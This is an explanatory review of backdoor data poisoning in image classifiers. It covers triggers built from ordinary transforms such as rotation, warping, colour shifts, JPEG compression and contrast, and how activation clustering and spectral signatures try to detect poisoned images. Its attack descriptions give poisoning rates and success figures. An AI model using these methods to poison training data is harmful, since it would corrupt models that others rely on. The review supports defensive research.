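# Detecting poisoned training images when the backdoor trigger is an ordinary image transform

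## What is a backdoor in training data, and what does it mean to detect it?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor classifies ordinary photographs about as accurately as one without a backdoor, but it assigns photographs that contain the trigger to a class the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. Attackers can plant a backdoor without touching the model itself by altering some of the images it learns from, which researchers call data poisoning.

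In the simplest case, the backdoor trigger is a coloured square. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, holds 50,000 small training photographs, split equally among ten classes such as horses, ships and dogs. An attacker takes 500 of them from the nine classes other than dogs, paints a small red square on each, changes the labels to "dog" and puts the images back. Somebody else then trains a classifier on the whole set in the ordinary way. Training adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit the labels. The 500 altered images have little in common except the square, so the model learns to associate the square with the label "dog". The attacker can then make the model classify a new photograph of a horse as a dog by painting the square on it.

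Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use almost exactly this example in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* and give the attacker two goals. The trigger must reliably change the model's predictions, and the model must perform normally on clean images, since a drop in accuracy would reveal the tampering.

The 500 poisoned images in the example are 1% of the whole training set, a share called the poisoning rate. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) needed as few as 250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, or 0.5%, to make a model misclassify more than 90% of the test images that carried the trigger, though some of their triggers needed twice as many.

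Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the patch attack in *BadNets*. A patch trigger is a fixed local pattern that the attacker adds to the image. Their triggers were a bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the corner of a handwritten digit, and a Post-it-sized sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower on a traffic sign. With each of the three stickers, the model classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs stayed within about three percentage points of a normal model's. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

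### What the attacker and the defender can do

Gu and his co-authors considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model, so their attacker could change the training procedure or even set the weights by hand. Work on detecting poisoned images mostly assumes a weaker attacker, who can alter only some of the data. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this the standard threat model for backdoor poisoning, in which the adversary controls a small portion of the training set and the victim trains a model on that set from scratch.

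Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, list malicious data curators, malicious crowd workers and any compromised data source as possible sources of poisoned data. If a dataset consists of links to images on the web, an attacker would not need an insider. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite earlier work showing that someone could have taken over 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image collection, by buying expired domains that its links still pointed to. Even that small share could be enough, since Khaddaj and colleagues point to evidence that around 100 poisoned examples can suffice on datasets of that scale.

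The defender holds the complete training set and decides how to train, but knows nothing about the attack. In the version Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) adopt in *SCR*, the defender does not know the trigger, the target class, the poisoning rate, or even whether anyone has poisoned the data. A detector therefore has to give sensible results on a clean dataset too, where every image it flags is a mistake.

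Many recent detectors also use a clean reference set, a small collection of images that the defender knows to be unpoisoned. Yang and colleagues use 30 images per class, whereas some early defences required 10,000 or more trusted images in total. Even a small set takes work, because somebody has to confirm that every image is clean. Han and colleagues report earlier experiments in which five defences of this type failed even though less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned.

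### Changing the label or keeping it

The red-square example is dirty-label poisoning because the attacker changed the labels. Anyone who looks at a horse labelled "dog" will see the error. The attacker also needs access to the labelling process, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry tested how easily such images can be found. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted the picture. A person who checked the 300 worst fits would have found about 20 of the poisoned images, and one is enough to make someone suspect an attack.

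In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so a dog with a red square is still labelled "dog". When Turner and colleagues stamped a patch on such images without altering them further, attack success passed 50% for only one class, even with a quarter of the target class poisoned. The model can already recognise the dog from its ears and muzzle, so training does little to make it rely on the square. To make the patch the easier clue, the researchers first made the images harder to recognise, either by using an image generator to blend them slightly towards another class or by adding small perturbations computed to mislead a classifier.

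Clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), but they are harder to spot by eye. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had slightly changed content and unchanged labels, so manual inspection is not a reliable defense against these attacks.

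The two kinds of poisoning also differ in the within-class share, the fraction of the target class that is poisoned. This share matters because many detectors examine one class at a time, and it can be much larger than the poisoning rate for the whole dataset. Let *p* be the poisoning rate and *q* the share of the dataset that belonged to the target class before the attack. Relabelled images from other classes enlarge the target class to *q* + *p*, so the within-class share is *p*/(*q* + *p*). *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the example of CIFAR-10, where *q* is 10%, so a poisoning rate of 10% means that half of the target class is poisoned. At a rate of 1%, the share is about 9%. Clean-label poisoning adds no images to the class, so the share is *p*/*q*, which is 10% at the same 1% rate.

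### What a representation is

Most detectors look for poisoned images by examining the numbers a model computes from each image before it produces an answer. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, starting with the brightness of the pixels. Layer *i* computes *a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ), where *a*ᵢ₋₁ is the list from the previous layer, *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are weights and constants set by training, and φ is a simple non-linear function. To get each new number, the layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies φ to the sum. The results, *a*ᵢ, are the layer's activations.

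The digit classifier in *BadNets* takes in a picture of 28 by 28 pixels as 784 numbers. Two layers of small filters scan it for local shapes, the next layer condenses the result into 512 numbers, and the last layer converts those into ten probabilities, one per digit. The 512 numbers are a representation of the picture, which is the vector of activations that a chosen layer computes for it. Qi and colleagues use the representation from just before the final layer, which is a common choice, but a detector can use any layer. Early layers typically respond to edges, while later ones capture features closer to what the picture shows.

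An image's representation can be thought of as a point in a space with 512 dimensions, where images lie near each other if the network extracts similar features from them. The network classifies both an ordinary dog and a horse with a red square as "dog". But Chen and colleagues argue that it relies on canine features in the first case and on horse features plus the trigger in the second, and that this difference should be visible in the activations. Gu and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in their traffic-sign models, where groups of neurons in the last filter layer became active only when the sticker was in the picture. Tran and colleagues found the signal too weak when they tried their detection method on raw pixels, although the same method worked on many of the later layers.

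### Train, score, remove, retrain

This suggests a procedure. The defender first trains a model on all the suspect data, letting it learn the backdoor, and uses this model only for detection. The defender runs every training image through it, collects the representations, and scores how suspicious each image looks, usually compared with other images that have the same label. The defender then removes the images that score above some threshold, trains a new model from scratch on the rest, and uses that one. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, the two classic detectors, differ mainly in how they score the images.

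Removing suspected images and retraining can work very well. In one attack that Tran and colleagues ran, the training data contained 500 poisoned images and the target class was "bird". The model trained on this data classified 89.8% of the triggered test images as birds. One round of removal left 7 poisoned images in the data, and after retraining the rate fell to 1.5%, close to the 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned images. Accuracy on clean photographs did not fall.

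Other defences examine the trained model or its inputs instead of the training data. Neural Cleanse, as *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) describes it, searches for small changes to the input that push images into one class, on the assumption that a backdoored model needs a smaller change than a clean one. This tests whether the model has a backdoor, which is useful to someone who downloaded it and never saw the training data. Run-time filters are meant to stop triggered images before the model classifies them. Neither approach identifies which training images to delete. A defender who holds the training set can hope for a clean dataset and a model that never learned the backdoor.

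### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues define it as the probability that *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t*, given that the true label of *x* is not *t*, where *f* is the model, *T* the operation that adds the trigger and *t* the target class. The condition excludes images that already belong to the target class, because classifying them correctly would count as a success even if the trigger had no effect. A clean model can also score above zero because it misclassifies some images. In one setting in Tran and colleagues' experiments, a clean model put 8% of the triggered images into the target class. A backdoored model's rate should therefore be compared with the clean model's rate in the same setting.

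The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or elimination rate, is the share of poisoned images that the detector flags. The false positive rate, or sacrifice rate, is the share of clean images that it flags. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), for example, spectral signatures flagged 135 images in a class of 700 clean and 100 poisoned images. In most of the tests, none of the 135 was poisoned, so the detection rate was zero and the false positive rate was 19%.

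A detector can catch most of the poisoned images and still leave enough for the backdoor to work. Suppose a set of 50,000 images contains 2,500 poisoned ones and a detector catches 90% of them. The 250 left are as many as Tran and colleagues needed to plant a working backdoor in a set of that size. The retrained model may well respond to the trigger as before, but it may not, because triggers differ in how many examples they require. In another of their runs, removal left 57 of 250 poisoned images, and attack success fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Careful researchers therefore retrain the model and measure attack success again, in addition to measuring the detection rate.

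Now suppose the same detector wrongly flags 5% of the clean images. That is 2,375 images, more than the number of poisoned ones it caught. If the attacker had poisoned only 250 images, the detector would discard about eleven clean images for every poisoned one. Clean images vastly outnumber poisoned ones in any realistic case, so how much the defence harms the dataset depends largely on its false positive rate.

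Published results show the same thing. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, a recent detector called PSBD flagged every CIFAR-10 image poisoned with the *BadNets* patch, but it also flagged 11.31% of the clean images, or roughly 5,600. Han and colleagues compared two defences against a related kind of poisoning, which targets a single test image and needs no trigger. Both reduced the attack's success rate to 5%, but one discarded about 900 images and the other more than 20,000. Discarding data does not help by itself. When Yang and colleagues removed at random as many images from each class as their own detector had flagged, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 after retraining was still about 94%.

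It also matters which clean images a detector removes. A detector that flags unusual images could remove most of the clean photographs that are unusual, such as those taken at a tilt, and the retrained model would then have few examples of them to learn from.

Researchers developed most of these detectors on patches and fixed patterns, which clean photographs almost never contain. A transform trigger is an ordinary operation on the whole image or object, such as a rotation, warp, colour shift or compression setting, and clean data contains the same operations. If a defender trains a model, scores the images, removes the suspicious ones and retrains, can they still find the poisoned images, and how many clean images must they remove along with them?

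## Which ordinary image transforms work as triggers?

Researchers have built working backdoors using rotation, translation, warping, colour shifts, reduced colour depth, compression and contrast. Most of these attacks date from 2021 to 2023. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, treats input transformations as one of four broad types of trigger, alongside patches, patterns blended faintly into the whole image, and semantic triggers, which are meaningful features of the scene.

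### Three meanings of "natural"

Researchers often call transform triggers "natural", but they use the word for three different properties, and a trigger can have one without the others.

A trigger is natural-looking if a person who sees the altered image notices nothing odd about it. *Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the term this way, requiring triggered images to pass human inspection.

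A trigger is naturally occurring if its effect already appears in clean images. *INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) uses a contrast-based trigger because every dataset contains some high-contrast images.

A trigger is physically producible if the attacker can create it in front of the camera, for example by tilting a sign, without editing the image file.

*Everyone Can Attack* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses "natural" more loosely, for any attack that relies on a mechanism nobody designed for malicious purposes, such as the "save as" button in an image editor. This definition concerns only the tool, so an attack can qualify however the image looks and however common the change is.

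A trigger that looks natural helps the attacker get past people who inspect the data, and one that can be produced physically lets the attacker use the backdoor on a camera in the street. Whether the trigger occurs naturally matters most to a defender who searches the training set with a detector, because clean images with the same change may look as suspicious as the poisoned ones.

Whether a transform works as a trigger depends on its setting, such as the angle of a rotation, as well as the operation. Many photographed road signs lean by a few degrees, but hardly any lean by 45. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Just Rotate it*, chose rotation because a large angle makes an ordinary stop sign very unusual. Attackers have a reason to prefer unusual settings, since a model learns a trigger more easily when few correctly labelled images contain it.

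### Rotation

Wu and his co-authors designed an attack in which the attacker rotates a few training images by a fixed angle and gives them the target label, but has no influence on how the victim trains the model. They tested it on a set of faces and on GTSRB, which has about 39,000 training photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

Rotating a rectangular image normally leaves black triangles in the corners, and a model could learn those as the trigger instead of the rotation. To rule this out, the researchers rotated a larger area of each original photograph and then cropped it, so that real background filled the corners.

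Experiments on traffic signs tested two versions of the rotation attack. In one, the attacker rotates only stop signs, labels them as 20 km/h speed limits and later uses the backdoor only on stop signs. In the other, the poisoned images come from many classes and the backdoor is meant to work on any sign.

| Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs only | 0.01% | 14.7% | 62.0% | 69.3% | 64.8% |
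| Stop signs only | 0.025% | 57.0% | 73.1% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Stop signs only | 0.05% | 65.9% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| Many classes | 0.30% | 32.3% | 59.7% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Many classes | 1% | 57.7% | 79.5% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| Many classes | 3% | 72.0% | 87.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |

Four stop signs rotated by 45 degrees, a poisoning rate of 0.01%, were enough to make the model misclassify about 69% of the stop signs rotated by that angle. A backdoor for every kind of sign needed about 1,200 images to reach a success rate near 89%. In every case, accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's 97.7%.

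The face dataset held 100 training photographs of each of 100 people, so a rate of 0.01% meant one poisoned photograph. At 45 degrees, that photograph produced a success rate of 100% in both face-recognition models tested. This figure is imprecise because there were only ten test photographs per person. When the backdoor had to work for everyone, ten poisoned photographs produced a success rate of 94.7% at 45 degrees in one of the models, but only 1.4% at 15 degrees.

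The 15-degree trigger was the weakest in almost every test. Wu and colleagues suspect that these images are hard for the model to separate from clean ones, many of which already lean slightly. An experiment with an object detector, a model that finds and labels several objects in one picture, supports this. The researchers pasted tilted bottles into 1% of the training images and labelled them "person". With a tilt of 15 degrees, the trigger worked 99% of the time, but the share of upright bottles the model recognised fell from 85.7% to 69.0%. With a tilt of 30 degrees, the share was 85.2%. The smaller tilt was close enough to normal that the backdoor also affected bottles without the trigger.

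The backdoor also responds to angles near the one the attacker chose. A traffic-sign model poisoned at 15 degrees was most vulnerable at 20. To explain this, the researchers assume that the tilt of clean images follows a bell curve *D* centred on zero, and that the tilt of poisoned images follows the same curve centred on the trigger angle, *D*ᵦ. If *p* is the poisoning rate, an ideal classifier assigns an image tilted by θ to the target class with probability

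*p* *D*ᵦ(θ) / [(1 − *p*) *D*(θ) + *p* *D*ᵦ(θ)].

As the tilt angle θ grows, clean images become rare faster than poisoned ones, so an image tilted by θ is more likely to be poisoned. The training set has too few steeply tilted images for the model to learn this pattern far beyond the trigger angle, so the most effective angle is only slightly larger than the trigger angle. When the researchers added more random rotation to the clean training images, the most effective angle moved further from the trigger angle, as this explanation predicts.

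An attacker can also estimate in advance which angles will work, because attack success was generally higher at angles where a clean model already did worse on rotated images. Success rose steeply over a range of about 20 degrees, in one setting from zero with a 30-degree trigger to almost 100% with a 50-degree one.

### Tilting a real sign

Rotation can also be done physically, and Wu and colleagues tested this outdoors. They taped a phone with a levelling app to a real stop sign, turned the sign to each of the four trigger angles and took 30 photographs per angle. They then ran the photographs through models they had already poisoned with digitally rotated images.

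With 0.05% of the training set poisoned, the model misclassified 94% of the photographs at 45 degrees, 88% at both 30 and 90 degrees, and only 52% at 15 degrees. With four poisoned training images, the 15-degree trigger never worked.

Rotating an image file turns the background along with the sign, but the background behind a tilted real sign stays level. Since the backdoor worked in both cases, the models must have learned mostly from the sign itself. The attack also worked on poor-quality images. Heavy JPEG compression and noise reduced its success rate by no more than about ten percentage points, though blurring reduced it by about 30. The test shows that the attack can work outdoors, but all the photographs are of one sign against one background, so they are little evidence of how reliable it would be on other roads and in other weather.

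In a second physical test, the researchers tilted a bottle that had not appeared in the training images, and the poisoned object detector labelled it a person with more than 80% confidence. They showed this in a video and gave no success rate.

### Rotation and translation with cover images

Earlier research had found that flipping or shrinking a test image can disable a patch trigger, because it changes the patch's position or appearance. *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead uses spatial transforms as triggers. One version rotates the image 16 degrees anticlockwise, and the other moves it six pixels to the right, nearly a fifth of the width of the 32-pixel images used in the paper.

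At a 5% poisoning rate, both triggers succeeded more than 99.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Clean accuracy fell by up to 1.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less than one point on GTSRB.

These results are much stronger than the earlier ones at 15 degrees, but the attacker in *BATT* also changes much more of the data. Besides poisoning 5% of the images, the attacker transforms all the others by a random amount, up to 10 degrees in either direction for the rotation attack and up to three pixels for the translation attack, and leaves their labels correct. Images that carry the trigger or something similar but keep their correct label are known as cover images. With them, the model learns to classify an image tilted by 10 degrees correctly and one tilted by 16 degrees as the target class. Using them this way requires altering the entire dataset, whereas attackers are usually assumed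 to control only a small part of it. Someone who publishes a whole dataset could do this, but not someone who contributes a few hundred images to it.

It is also unclear how much of the success comes from the transform alone. CIFAR-10 images have no spare background around them, so rotating or shifting one leaves a gap at the edges. Xu and colleagues do not say how they filled this gap, and its size may have helped the model recognise the trigger.

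Settings close to the chosen one also activated the backdoor to some extent, but the success rate fell sharply at settings further away. Very small rotations and shifts worked poorly as triggers and lowered clean accuracy, much as the 15-degree tilt did in the bottle experiment. The researchers also photographed real traffic signs with an iPhone at different angles. The model assigned every sign photographed at the trigger angle to the target class and classified the others correctly, but the researchers do not report how many photographs they took.

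### Warping

Nguyen and Tran introduced the best-known warping attack in *WaNet* (2021). A warp moves the contents of an image by small distances that vary smoothly from place to place, like slightly stretching a picture printed on rubber. A warping field specifies how far and in which direction each part moves. The trigger applies the same field to every image, but which pixels change depends on the picture.

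The researchers intended the networks to recognise the warp, but the networks at first learned to recognise small pixel-level artefacts that the warping operation left behind. They still achieved high accuracy on both clean and triggered images. Nguyen and Tran responded by adding a "noise mode" to training, which Yang, Nguyen and colleagues describe as necessary for the attack to be effective. The same problem can affect evaluations of detectors on transform triggers, because a method that seems to find warped images may be finding traces of the software that warped them.

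WaNet's reported attack success rate varies with the set-up. *BppAttack*, by Wang, Zhai and Ma, gave the attacker full control of training and measured 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.8% on GTSRB. Xu and colleagues' comparison, with 5% of the data poisoned, measured 96.8% on CIFAR-10 and 67.7% on GTSRB.

WaNet's warped images look fairly natural, though the warp itself may not occur naturally. Lenses do distort photographs, but there is no reason to expect them to produce the attacker's particular warping field. Nguyen and Tran say the attack also works physically, but a real object does not warp this way on its own, so an attacker would presumably have to show the camera an already warped picture.

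### Colour shifts

The trigger in *Color Backdoor* adds the same shift *t* = (*t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃) to every pixel, so a pixel with colour *p* = (*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃) becomes *p* + *t*. The three numbers can stand for red, green and blue, or for brightness and colour separately. The result resembles a photograph taken in different light or with the wrong white balance, so milder versions of the trigger occur in clean data.

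A colour change can be large and still go unnoticed. According to Jiang and colleagues, the original and triggered images have very different colour styles, but someone who sees only the triggered image has nothing to compare it with. People also tend to recognise objects by shape more than by colour.

A larger shift is easier for the model to learn but more likely to make the image look unrealistic. The researchers therefore searched automatically for a shift that a quickly trained substitute model learned well and that kept the image similar enough to the original. With a poisoning rate of 5%, the chosen shifts succeeded 97.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, 96.3% on CIFAR-100, 99.7% on GTSRB and 98.2% on ImageNet. With a poisoning rate of 3%, success rates were between 93% and 97%.

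The search helped, but shifts chosen at random still succeeded 84% to 92% of the time. Random changes of hue and saturation during training left the success rate on CIFAR-10 between 82% and 97%, depending on how the attacker encoded the colours. However, the attack lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 71.7% to 69.1% at a 5% poisoning rate and to 66.5% at 10%, a drop that a careful defender might notice.

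Jiang and colleagues also compared their trigger, a uniform colour shift, with another ordinary colour transform, an Instagram-style photo filter. The filter worked 99.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 23.2% after JPEG compression of the test images. In the same test, WaNet fell from 96.1% to 13.1%, while the colour shift stayed at 96.9%. They say the colour shift can also be produced physically, which seems plausible because coloured lighting changes the colours in a scene.

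### Reduced colour depth

*BppAttack* takes its name from "bits per pixel". A digital image usually stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, and the attack rounds these to a smaller number, 32 by default. If an image has *m* bits per value and the attacker keeps *d*, a value *x* becomes

round(*x* (2ᵈ − 1) / (2ᵐ − 1)) × (2ᵐ − 1) / (2ᵈ − 1).

With *m* = 8 and *d* = 5, a brightness of 100 becomes about 99, and no value changes by more than about four levels. Rounding can turn a smooth sky into visible bands, so the attack then applies dithering, a standard technique that passes each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours so the average colour of an area stays about right.

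Wang and colleagues tested whether people could spot triggered images. They explained the attack to 40 people and asked them to sort 50 traffic-sign images, 25 clean ones and a triggered copy of each, into clean and triggered. People misclassified 49% of the images when the trigger was reduced colour depth, no better than guessing, compared with 31% for WaNet and 5% for patches. Reduced colour depth looked the most natural of all the triggers compared. It also occurs in clean data, for instance in pictures once saved as GIFs, which allow only 256 colours, but an attacker cannot produce it by rearranging a scene.

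Wang and colleagues' backdoor worked on more than 99.7% of triggered images in all four datasets they used. But their attacker also controls the training process, because models had trouble learning such small changes through ordinary training. They therefore also trained the model to ignore other small, misleading changes, so that it learns this trigger precisely. We can't tell from these success rates how well the same poisoned images would work if the defender trained the model normally.

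### Lossy compression

Formats such as JPEG and WebP make files smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice, especially fine variations in colour. This leaves faint artefacts across the whole image. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack in which saving an image in such a format is the trigger. The attacker needs no machine-learning knowledge and no access to training.

With the default JPEG setting and a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded on 99% of triggered images in MNIST (handwritten digits) and on nearly all of them in CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA (celebrity faces). With a poisoning rate of 1%, it succeeded on 88% of triggered images in MNIST and at least 99% in each of the other datasets.

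Stronger JPEG compression makes a more effective trigger. With only about 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (0.1%), attack success was close to 100% at a JPEG quality of 30 and declined as quality rose. The clean-label version followed the same pattern. Compressing 10% of the target class at a quality of 30 was enough on CIFAR-10, but GTSRB required compressing half of the target class at a quality of 20.

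Images in one format sometimes triggered a backdoor trained with another. A CIFAR-10 model poisoned with WebP images misclassified 92% of JPEG images, but one poisoned with JPEG images misclassified only 41% of WebP images.

JPEG compression looks natural and is one of the most common changes to photographs from the web, but most of these tests do not reflect that. MNIST and CIFAR-10 images come uncompressed and GTSRB images come in a lossless format, so the poisoned images were the only ones in the training set that the researchers had saved as JPEGs. CelebA is more realistic because all of its images are already JPEGs. The attacker compresses the poisoned ones a second time, and the attack still reached 100% success with 1% of the images poisoned. The backdoor can evidently work even when every clean image has also been compressed, although this evidence comes from a single dataset.

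### Contrast that is already in the data

Variance is a measure of how much the brightness of an image's pixels differs from their average. A photograph of a black cat on snow has a high variance and a foggy landscape has a low one. To use it as a trigger, Liu and colleagues convert the image to greyscale and calculate

*S* = Σ(*G* − *E*)² / (*n* − 1),

where *G* is the brightness of each pixel, *E* the average brightness and *n* the number of pixels.

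In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker calculates *S* for every training image, sets a threshold that, say, 1% of the images exceed, and relabels those images as the target class without altering any pixels. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker increases the contrast of a new image until its variance passes the threshold. With 1% of the training set poisoned, this succeeded 98% to 99.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96% to 97.5% of the time on GTSRB, depending on the model.

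This trigger occurs the most naturally of those covered here, since the poisoned images are unmodified photographs with wrong labels. But the attacker relabels every image whose variance is above the threshold, so the only correctly labeled high-variance images left in the training set are those that already belonged to the target class. High variance, which was common in the clean data, therefore becomes a reliable sign of the target class.

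In the clean-label version, the attacker adds small misleading perturbations to a few hundred images of the target class and raises their contrast. The attacker then removes the counterexamples by lowering the contrast of high-variance images in other classes. The attack worked about 99% of the time on both datasets with one of the models.

The more recent *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes an attack that also leaves the training images unaltered and uses features already in the dataset, but selects them automatically. For ordinary classification these were mostly colour features. In one variant of CIFAR-10 the attack used image borders, apparently because so many of the images had them. On CIFAR-10, its success rate stayed close to 100% even after compression, blurring, colour shifts or small geometric changes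 to the test images.

### Patterns that only resemble transforms

Some triggers affect the whole image and may look natural, but they are closer to a full-image patch than to an ordinary transform such as a rotation or a colour shift. Any image can be described as a sum of waves, with broad waves making up large areas of light and dark and fine waves making up edges and texture. A frequency-domain attack changes the strength of a few chosen waves. This adds a faint pattern across the picture that cameras and editing programs would not normally produce. SIG, an earlier attack that lays a regular wave pattern over each image, belongs in the same group.

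Reflections are harder to classify because they appear naturally in photographs taken through glass, but an attack that uses them adds content from a second picture. Hats and sunglasses are also common in clean photographs and easy to add to a real scene, but they add an object instead of transforming the image.

Not every attack that involves compression uses it as the trigger. In *Everyone Can Attack* the compression itself is the trigger, but in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) the trigger is a frequency pattern designed to survive compression. The 2026 experiments also found that FTrojan, an older frequency-domain attack, is very sensitive to recompression, even if the attacker adds its pattern before the image is first compressed. A defender could therefore disrupt a trigger like FTrojan's by recompressing the images, but this would do little against a uniform colour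 shift.

Recent defence research still relies heavily on the older attacks. *Lite-BD* (2026) first tests which of ten image operations, including rotation, JPEG compression and colour changes, best disable triggers in CIFAR-10 images. The five attacks in that test are the *BadNets* patch, a blended pattern, SIG, WaNet and BppAttack. The test uses rotation, compression and colour changes only as possible defences, not as triggers.

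## How do activation clustering and spectral signatures find poisoned images?

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both published in 2018, examine the training images one class at a time. Both methods assume that a backdoored model represents the poisoned images of the target class differently enough from the clean ones for a defender to tell them apart. Qi and colleagues call this assumption latent separability, and define it to mean that the poisoned and clean images of the target class form separate clusters in representation space, while the images of any other class form a single cluster. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that a detector built on this assumption can fail when the assumption is false.

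### Splitting a class in two

After training a model on the suspect data, the defender records each image's activations in the last hidden layer. Chen and colleagues found that on the handwritten digits of MNIST, using this layer alone worked better than combining it with earlier layers, which they suspect mostly add noise.

The defender then sorts the activations by class and compresses them. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, similar images are almost as far apart as different ones. Chen and colleagues therefore reduce each image's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which separates data into statistically independent signals. Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well as ten. Principal component analysis, a more common technique that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, worked less well.

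Next, an algorithm called k-means divides the class's images into two clusters. It places two centres among the points, assigns each image to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this put poisoned and clean images into different clusters more than 99% of the time.

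But k-means returns two clusters even when a class contains no poisoned images, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned.

### Deciding whether a cluster is poisoned

Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide whether a cluster is poisoned. The quickest is to compare cluster sizes. If 15% of a class is poisoned, the smaller cluster should contain about 15% of the images, whereas a clean class tends to split roughly in half. The defender chooses the largest share of a class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned, and treats any cluster below that share as poisoned.

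Another option is the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well clusters fit the data. For each image, let *a* be its average distance from the other images in its own cluster and *b* its average distance from the images in the other cluster. The image's score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

and the score of the class is the average over its images. A score near 1 means two compact, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if it scores above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, and then removing the smaller cluster.

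In exclusionary reclassification, the slowest option, the defender removes a cluster, trains a new model on the remaining data, and uses it to classify the removed images. Let *l* be the number of removed images that the new model assigns to their training label, and *p* the number it assigns to the most common other class. If the removed images were horses labelled "dog", a model that never learned the backdoor should mostly classify them as horses, so *l*/*p* will be close to zero. If they were ordinary dogs, the ratio will be high. By default, the defender treats a cluster as poisoned if the ratio is below 1.

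Chen and colleagues tested all three rules on ten classes, once with poisoned images and once without. The table shows six of the ten. The traffic signs come from LISA, a dataset of signs cropped from dashboard video. The attacker poisoned 30% of the warning signs and 15% of every other class.

| Class | Smaller cluster: poisoned / clean | Silhouette score: poisoned / clean | Ratio *l*/*p*: poisoned / clean |
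|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 15.18 |
| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 23.74 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |

Exclusionary reclassification was correct for all ten classes by a wide margin, and Chen and colleagues recommend it. The other two rules were less reliable, even on this data.

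### When the rules mislead

The size rule can flag clean classes because they do not always split evenly. The clean images of the digit 4 split 30 to 70, almost exactly like the poisoned warning signs. A 35% threshold, which several later studies use, would have flagged two of the ten clean classes.

It also fails when an attacker poisons too much of a class. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, applied the 35% threshold to CIFAR-10 images with a small white square in the corner. The detector caught 92% of the poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 1% and 96% at 5%. At 10% it caught none, and in five repeated runs it flagged no images in any class, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. At 5%, poisoned images make up a third of the target class, just below the threshold, but at 10% they make up half,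 so neither cluster is small enough to look suspicious. In five further runs on clean data, the detector flagged nothing in three but wrongly flagged 1,499 and 1,731 images in the other two.

Silhouette scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In Chen and colleagues' test, two poisoned classes scored 0.10 or less, while clean classes scored up to 0.11. They report that each class scored higher when poisoned than when clean, but the warning signs scored 0.09 both times. A clean reference set would show what score to expect from a clean class, but the method would then need trusted data, and not needing it is one of its main advantages.

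Later work found the same problem on other datasets. In *PiDAn* (2022), clean and poisoned classes both scored between 0.08 and 0.14, so no threshold could separate them. In a test in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of clean images scored higher than sets that included backdoor images. The right threshold also depends on the type of data, according to *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020).

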